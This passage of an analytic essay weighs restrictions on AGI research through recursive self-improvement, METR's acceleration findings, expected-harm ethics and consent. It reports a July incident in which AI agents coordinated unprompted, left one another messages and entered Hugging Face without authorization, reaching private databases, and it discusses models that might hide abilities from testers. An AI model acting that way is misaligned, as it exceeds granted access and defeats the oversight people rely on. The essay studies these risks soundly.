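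Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger to agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. They suggest reducing the danger by narrowing a system's knowledge, limiting its actions, shortening the period over which it can plan or having a second AI check its proposed actions. The sorting office example shows how much the planning period matters. Cutting the agent's possible actions from 20 to four would still leave 4^50 sequences, about 10^30, far too many to test. Keeping all 20 actions but allowing only five steps would leave 3.2 million, and a computer could try every one in a simulated office. However, the shorter limit would also prevent most of the work people want agents to do.

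Their more ambitious proposal is a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Asked about a smudged envelope, it might give a 70% chance that the letter was for Leeds and a 25% chance that it was for Leigh. It would have no goal of getting the letter delivered. Even an answer can influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. For this reason, users could ask for predictions about a world in which the Scientist AI didn't exist.

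Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use this system in their research, including research on building more intelligent AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before the mail agent logged in to a new computer, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the login if that probability was above a limit people had set. The guardrail would have to recognise harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps, which is also why agents are hard to test.

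A Scientist AI could also become part of an agent. A user could ask which action was most likely to get the mail sorted, carry it out, describe the result and ask again. If a short program did this instead, the program and the Scientist AI together would pursue a goal, even though the Scientist AI had none. The 2025 paper is a research plan that proposes several defences against hidden agency, but it does not show that the plan will work. If the plan works, people could have much of the benefit of general intelligence at far lower risk. A ban on all AGI research could forbid this project along with the agents it was meant to replace.

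### Dangerous narrow systems, and general systems made from narrow ones

A system can be narrow and still capable of causing a catastrophe. A missile-warning system might have only two outputs, "attack" and "no attack", yet its worst error could start a nuclear war. The mail sorter is safe largely because its outputs only send mail to bins. Aguirre would generally make rules stricter as systems become more general and capable, but he thinks an expert virology system probably needs stricter rules even if it is narrow and only answers questions. Someone could use its answers to make a disease more dangerous.

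Defenders of the contrast between general and narrow systems can reply that regulators know from a narrow system's purpose which dangers to guard against. Biosecurity officials can control access to the virology system, and an air force can require officers to confirm a warning before acting on it. A general agent might need both sets of rules, plus others for dangers nobody had anticipated. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it can no longer claim that narrow automation is harmless in itself. Yampolskiy's phrase "certainly ethical" is true of sorting mail and checking spelling, but that doesn't make every other one-task system safe.

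The engineer Eric Drexler raised a different difficulty in 2019 with a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that general ability could come from a large collection of task-specific services, including services that develop new services, without anyone building a single general agent. In the sorting office, one service might read addresses, another plan the vans' routes and a third answer complaints. Together they could run the whole operation. Aguirre welcomes such designs because people could monitor how the parts work together and no part would be close to AGI. But the model complicates any attempt to restrict AGI while leaving narrow AI alone, since every component could pass as narrow while the collection did nearly everything an AGI could do.

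How dangerous the collection of services would be depends on what coordinates it. If a manager decides which service to use and checks the results, she limits what the services can do together. If another program decides, and can call any service in any order, the whole system is an agent with a very long list of possible actions. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss a related claim, that intelligence is just a bundle of rules of thumb for particular tasks. They reply that a machine that had mastered all of our rules of thumb would still be dangerous. That is plausible if something in the machine can combine the rules to pursue a goal, but less clear if the rules remain separate.

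In the July incident, the agents worked together although OpenAI had set them separate tasks and had not asked them to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is some evidence that a collection of systems can do more than its members can separately, but these agents were general systems that could write to one another, divide up work and change their plans. A route planner and an address reader would not organise themselves this way unless someone gave them the means.

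### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether general intelligence would give a machine much power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They accept that such technologies can transform society, but they expect the change to take decades and people to remain in control of it. They distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. An agent that designed the best possible postal network would not own any vans or have the authority to close a sorting office. Someone would have to grant it that authority, and a cautious manager would first try it in one office during a quiet month.

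A capable model changes society in stages. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, the development of products from it and the spread of those products, and he describes a big gap between models and products. Firms and regulators can notice faults at each stage. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are also sceptical of writers who expect AGI to do away with institutions. They complain that such writers treat AGI as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve whatever is impure in those institutions.

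*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. The reply does not call for a halt, but argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must keep control of its direction and must not slow its defensive work while adversaries speed up their attacks.

The events of July tested the view that institutions limit what AI can do, and the results were mixed. OpenAI had an early warning on 4 July, when its agents' activity caused an outage. Over the next few days the company investigated, paused a number of tests and replaced the affected system. Replacing it erased the messages that agents had been leaving for one another. OpenAI approved restarting experiments on 7 July, and by the following evening the new agents were also communicating with one another.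 The agents entered Hugging Face without authorization. Hugging Face eventually shut them out, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected, but by then the agents had reached several private databases.

The distinction between intelligence and power is weakest for work done entirely on computers, because an agent with enough skill can take access that nobody has granted. The distinction is stronger where the agent needs people, vehicles or buildings. For example, an agent that broke into the postal service's computers could misroute every letter, but it would still need postal workers to deliver them.

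## Does recursive self-improvement make AGI research different in kind?

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so it may be among the first kinds of work that a capable AI can take over. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described where this could lead if a machine were far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this "ultraintelligent machine" could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

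I. J. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) quotes the sentence without that condition.

Good's argument has a gap even before the question of control comes up. Each machine could design a better one, but with smaller and smaller improvements. If the first redesign adds 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become 22% better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. Yampolskiy's 2013 case against AGI research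 also relies on self-improvement, so it needs a similar assumption.

### Rewriting a program and building its successor

In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. Self-modification changes a program's code without improving it, as when a computer virus scrambles its code to hide from antivirus software. Self-improvement makes a program better at a fixed task, but the gains soon run out. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster on the first attempt and 3% faster on the second, and after a few more rounds no improvements would remain. Recursive self-improvement requires each version to be better than the last at making the next one. A system that buys more memory doesn't qualify, though one that invents a faster kind of memory might. Yampolskiy knew of no working example at the time and wrote that recursive self-improvement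 had not been proven possible.

Yampolskiy also separates direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from indirect forms such as a team of people and AI. The loop that exists today is indirect. A company's current model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, while people choose most of the goals. The company then trains a new network, with new weights, in a data centre, and the old model stays unchanged. Yampolskiy hesitated to call such teamwork self-improvement because the human scientists were not getting any smarter.

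This difference affects both the danger and the theoretical objections. A program that rewrote its own code might do so in minutes on a single computer, whereas training a frontier model takes weeks and many chips, which gives people a chance to intervene. But several of the obstacles that Yampolskiy lists apply mainly to a program working alone on itself. For example, it might be too complex to understand its own workings. Engineers don't fully understand neural networks either, but they improve them by training new ones and testing the results.

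Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that solves the problem, the rewriting would count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. But the proof uses "can" to mean both being able to solve a problem now and being able to become a program that solves it. A woman who can't read Greek may be able to learn it, but that doesn't mean she can already read it.

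Another of his obstacles applies equally to today's loop. Developers have to know whether a change is an improvement. This is hard when a new version plays better chess but worse poker, and harder when the new version is more intelligent than the people who set the tests.

Feedback alone does not make AI research unusual. Engineers use computers to design faster chips, which go into the next computers. That loop has run for decades without runaway progress, partly because a chip that is twice as fast doesn't double the number of chip designers. An AI that could do a researcher's whole job would remove this limit, because a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

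### A simple growth model

A short equation shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. If AI does all the research, the growth rate of AI software quality, *A*, can be modelled as *k·A*^(λ−β), where *k* sets the starting pace, λ is the return to research effort, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. λ is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and lower if the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Better software speeds up growth by supplying more research effort, but slows it by leaving fewer easy improvements.

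After *A* doubles once, the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times as high, so the next doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ−β = 0.2 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten doublings together | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |

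With λ−β at 0.2, each doubling is about 13% shorter than the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 93 months. Software quality would become infinite before the end of the eighth year. That can't happen, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but it could describe several years of very rapid change first. At −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and software still becomes about 1,000 times better, but over 20 years.

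The equation leaves out computing power. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and better software does not create more chips. Suppose research depends equally on the AI's effort and on the experiments a fixed stock of chips can run. Doubling software quality then multiplies the research input by only about 1.4, which halves the contribution of λ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.3, and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. A company could offset this by buying more chips, as long as factories could make them and power stations could supply the electricity.

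Slow experiments instead limit how short each doubling can be. If every doubling needs at least one three-month training run, the doublings in the first column of the table get shorter until the eleventh and then stay at three months. From then on, software still gets 16 times better every year, though this is not an explosion in the mathematical sense.

People can be a bottleneck too. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Claude already writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it.

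### How much of the research can AI do?

Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that under standard economic assumptions, each researcher's output still more than doubled if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

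Claude performs best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the original speed, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Each model started from the same code, so the comparison between them is fair. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient that code was, however, so a 52-fold gain here doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

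In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked a group of agents whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. For example, if those two models got 60% and 80% of answers right, a method that got the strong model to 70% using only the weak supervisor's guidance would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

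Choosing what to do next is harder for Claude. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, leaving room for improvement, and showed various models only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that Claude would be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but they don't show that it has better judgement than the researcher overall.

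OpenAI measures the share of delegated research tasks that its agents complete on their own. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

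Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so some of the rise may reflect better delegation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also points out that an agent can report that it has finished when its work contains mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. A 54% failure rate would be a serious problem for a system working alone, because research consists of many steps that depend on one another. If an agent had to complete five such tasks in a row, and its chances on each were independent, it would complete all five about 2% of the time.

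The main ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in their work on GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). They developed some ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

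Anthropic doubts that this human advantage would hold back progress much. It argues that most advances come from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. That reasonably describes the past decade. But if AI greatly sped up the routine work, the rare ideas could become the limit on progress, because the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go (Amdahl's law).

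### Is progress speeding up?

An AI can take over many research tasks without making the whole company much faster, so evidence about tasks isn't enough to show whether the self-improvement loop is accelerating. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

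METR then looked for the cause. The computing power Anthropic used to train its models had been growing no faster than before, so it could not explain why progress had sped up. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic using AI in its own research. If so, without that help the company would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

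The 80% figure is much less secure than the 1.9 because it is a judgement and readers can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that the missing details could help other developers go faster.

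The index has its own weaknesses. It covers well-specified tasks with easily verified answers, which may be the tasks at which AI has improved most. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. OpenAI's own figures suggest a smaller change. Its version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year since late 2024 estimated by Epoch AI, which created the index. Because the two periods overlap, the comparison may hide some acceleration.

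Researchers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. By October, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at about 12 times on average. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence. It had good reason to, because software developers in its early 2025 trial took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. For some of the same developers in a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The true reduction could be larger, since the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

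One year of faster progress cannot show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Rodriguez describes a graph on which the line of test scores suddenly gets about twice as steep. That could be a one-off gain, in which AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays there, or the early part of an explosion, in which each new model speeds up research further. Only the scores of later models can show which is happening. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it said that it was not confident, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

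People still direct the use of AI to improve AI. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI research already differs from chip design in degree, because AI can do more of the researcher's work than a chip can. It would differ in kind if AI could also choose the goals and judge the results, because human effort would then no longer limit the pace.

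### Forecasts and the case against an explosion

METR's findings surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Before the assessment came out, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation could put full RSI less than a year away.

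Other forecasts are slower. A simple mathematical model listed in METR's *Notes* in February 2026 predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. The researcher Ege Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that full automation of work was probably still decades away. Erdil's forecast is much slower than Todd's, but someone who shares it can still allow for an early intelligence explosion. Even a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years would be large enough for a government to plan for.

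In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that the hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence, and that such a strong claim needs much more evidence than its defenders have supplied. His reasons for doubt are that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that growth runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

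One of Thorstad's examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of a computer chip required 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that λ be larger than β. Over those four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. If each doubling of density had also doubled research effort, the industry would have had far more than it needed to keep up the pace, and progress would have accelerated. Thorstad can answer that chips don't do research and that an automated laboratory would meet other limits, such as the supply of electricity. His argument about bottlenecks is therefore stronger than his argument about the difficulty of finding ideas.

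METR's evidence doesn't refute Thorstad, because he denies that growth will keep accelerating through many doublings, and METR measured about one doubling of the pace. It does weaken his starting presumption against acceleration. Forecasters who extend the trend to 2027 must assume that AI will soon acquire the judgement it now lacks, while those who expect a long delay must assume that a bottleneck will appear that METR did not see, even with access to the company's data. Neither assumption is safe. The disagreement is hard to resolve because moving the growth model's exponent from −0.2 to 0.2 turns a gradual slowdown into an explosion, and nobody has measured the exponent that precisely.

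### What speed adds to the case for restriction

Rapid self-improvement may leave people less time to find out that something is wrong, though speed itself doesn't make a machine hostile. Suppose thorough testing of a new model takes three months. If a new generation arrives every year, the developers can finish testing each model before they use it to build the next. If one arrives every three months, they must either leave the computers idle while they test or let a model they haven't finished testing help build its successor, and competition encourages the second choice.

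Errors could also pass from one generation to the next. Yampolskiy compares this to the build-up of harmful mutations, since bugs that are harmless at first are hard to detect and may combine later. Anthropic similarly worries that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations would be about 40%, whether those generations took ten years or one. Speed increases the danger only if it means each generation is checked less, or if it brings dangerous abilities before anyone knows how to check for them.

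Anthropic's early warning system shows how checking can fall behind. The company had said it would have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it reported that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published this conclusion on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in those 16 weeks. METR had unusual access and the company's cooperation, so an ordinary regulator might have taken longer.

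A product regulator might not have seen the relevant models. The recent part of METR's trend included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and had not released, though its own researchers could use them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Updates* records its January 2025 argument that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not enough. The Hugging Face incident took place during a company's internal testing. Rules that apply when a company sells a model would come too late to prevent harm of this kind, or to catch a flaw that had already passed into the next model.

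AI might also speed up safety research. The agents that studied weak supervisors were doing safety research, and OpenAI's documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Faster progress might not reduce safety if safety research accelerated as much as everything else. But some checks can't be sped up, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use, and people must still decide whether to trust the results. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full RSI safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Its chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

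These concerns support restrictions on automated AI R&D more directly than restrictions on AGI. A program that only made training code run faster could shorten the time between one frontier model and the next, but it would be narrow, so Yampolskiy's contrast between AGI and mail sorting would not support restricting it. A general model used only to answer customers' letters would not shorten that time. Some legislators have drafted bills against RSI itself, and these would have to cover tools that look like ordinary programming software. It would also be unsafe to delay restrictions until AI does all the research. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

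## Does the risk make the research wrong?

Even if AGI research carries some chance of catastrophe, through self-improvement or in some other way, it isn't necessarily wrong. A surgeon who operates on a failing heart may kill the patient, and a city that opens a new road can expect people to die on it, but few would call either immoral. Much depends on how large the risk is, what people get in return, and whether those who bear the risk have had any say.

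### Expected deaths

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström sees a similar choice in OpenAI's then-upcoming release of its model GPT-5, though he admits that the model could do far more good than a shorter taxi ride and that nobody knows the probability of disaster.

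Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people therefore amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many people as now die worldwide from all causes in 470 days. That figure is an average over a 99% chance that nobody is killed and a 1% chance that everybody is.

The number of expected deaths depends heavily on the probability: 800 million at 10%, 8,000 at one in a million, and eight at one in a billion. The benefits of a single good drug could outweigh eight deaths, but very little could outweigh 800 million. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and cites an estimate of 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These are informed guesses that nobody can check against past cases.

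The safe release of earlier models is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If each of 20 releases had carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe would still have been about 82%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk per release, but it is too short to distinguish a 1% risk from none, and it is weak evidence about the risk from more capable models.

Multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives lost becomes doubtful when the probability is very small. Häggström mentions an estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 10 billion expected lives lost. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, even a one-in-10^30 risk would be too high, and crossing a street would be too dangerous. Häggström considers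 future generations "an impractical detour" in this debate, because he thinks the danger to people now alive is large enough. A 1% risk doesn't raise this problem, since people deal with chances of that size all the time.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for AI's benefits. He calls this a "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The same problem arises with individual research projects. A board that judged them one at a time might approve ten million small contributions that each added one in a billion to the risk, for a total of 1%.

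### The cost of waiting

If AGI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He was responding in part to Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy's 2023 Nautilus article, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and who will eventually die of the disease if she refuses it.

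His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

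(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while safety research continues. Bostrom therefore adds a yearly rate at which that research reduces the remaining risk. Some of the resulting delays, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are:

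| Reduction in risk per year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Rearranging his formula gives the risk that remains at the best moment to launch, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best moment comes when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths. If research removes only 1% a year, waiting lowers the risk so slowly that the best moment comes when the chance is still 69%.

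Such risks can be acceptable in the model because success would give each living person 35 times as many years. The model assumes that a person's thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first, though Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With a 50% initial risk and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. When Bostrom assumes instead that people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch.

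The most important assumption is that only people now alive count. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, and in a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom declined to defend this assumption as the correct moral view. If future people count, extinction is vastly worse than a few decades' delay, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk. But counting future people doesn't mean waiting until the risk is zero, because war or a pandemic could end humanity during the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile only if that year's safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by more than other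 dangers lower the chance that humanity survives until then.

Bostrom also assumes that medicine without superintelligence would give people 40 more years of life. He concedes that if effective treatments for ageing were on the way, it might be best to wait 50 years, and that AI short of AGI might produce them. This concession is important for Yampolskiy's classification, which leaves narrow AI unrestricted. If narrow medical tools could raise remaining life expectancy to 700 years, the simple model's limit would fall from 97% to 50%, and at 1,300 years it would be about 7%.

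Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI exists, and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the real system. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström responded in *Full speed ahead* that he finds such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so under Bostrom's model he has more reason to hurry than most people, but he fears AI will kill him before he is 65.

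A 97% limit is far too high to guide policy because it depends on so many favourable assumptions. But people would still die during a delay, and anyone defending a ban with no end date would have to justify about 62 million deaths a year if AGI could have prevented them all. That number could be much lower if narrow AI delivered most of the same treatments.

### The burden of proof

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Klotz (2026) applies this principle to AGI in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. He wants to put the burden of proof on proponents to show that the risks are manageable, rather than on opponents to show that they aren't. He says explicitly that this does not amount to a prohibition.

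Klotz bases this view on evolution. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has invented nuclear weapons. He argues that a general problem solver acquires dangerous abilities along with useful ones. An AGI that faithfully pursued human goals would therefore still be dangerous, and its makers could not meet their burden just by giving it the right goals.

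The evolutionary evidence is thin. Klotz compares a single human species with a whole group of related crabs, and he admits that he looks only at lineages that happened to survive. He also takes seriously the objection that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. But the case for putting the burden on developers can be made without this evidence. Developers are proposing to create the danger, they know the most about their systems, and a mistake might be impossible to undo.

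Shifting the burden of proof to developers settles little until someone says how much proof is enough. Requiring them to prove that catastrophe is impossible amounts to a ban, while accepting their own assurances changes nothing. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, warns that researchers whose careers and stock options depend on AI are poor judges of its dangers, and recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Someone who doesn't profit from the answer therefore needs to judge the proof.

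Häggström cites the 1945 atomic test and the 2023 release of GPT-4 as cases where developers went ahead with the question of safety still open. The physicists who assessed the danger of the atomic test called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model as "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and also called for more research. Häggström doubts that current testing could ever meet the burden of proof for a truly dangerous model, because a model that detected it was being tested could hide its abilities. Testers could trust the result only if they already knew that the model wasn't deceiving them.

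Precaution can also be an argument against a ban, because people may die of diseases that the research could have helped treat, and those deaths are irreversible. But people can lift a ban they come to regret, while nobody would be left to correct an extinction. However, Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent. A sensible precautionary rule would therefore state in advance what evidence would allow the work to resume.

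### Consent

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy decides for herself whether to have surgery, but AGI developers would in effect impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more to gain from launching early than the young and healthy, so no single launch date would suit everyone.

Yampolskiy has argued that people couldn't give informed consent even if developers asked for it, because they would need to know what they were agreeing to, and nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. This argument goes too far, because people can knowingly accept uncertainty. The first volunteer to take a new drug can do so once doctors tell her that its effects are unknown. The harder problem is that an AGI project, unlike a drug trial, can't leave out the people who refuse.

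Häggström discusses this problem using a 2006 paper by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No project that affects many people could go ahead if each of them had a veto, but Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when some people have no veto, because they can't opt out. For example, pedestrians have never agreed to the risk of being hit by a passing car, and a society that needed every pedestrian's agreement would have no cars and probably no ambulances.

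Driving puts pedestrians at risk without their individual consent, but it is acceptable for reasons that mostly don't apply to AGI. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and can vote for politicians who set speed limits. Drivers need a licence, and their insurance can compensate the people they injure. Even the worst crash leaves millions of people alive to change the rules. If AGI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from it.

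Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it. Governments allow most things by default, so it is a weak reply for companies to say that elected governments already allow their work. Even an ideal American election would give no say to people in Kenya, who would face the same risk.

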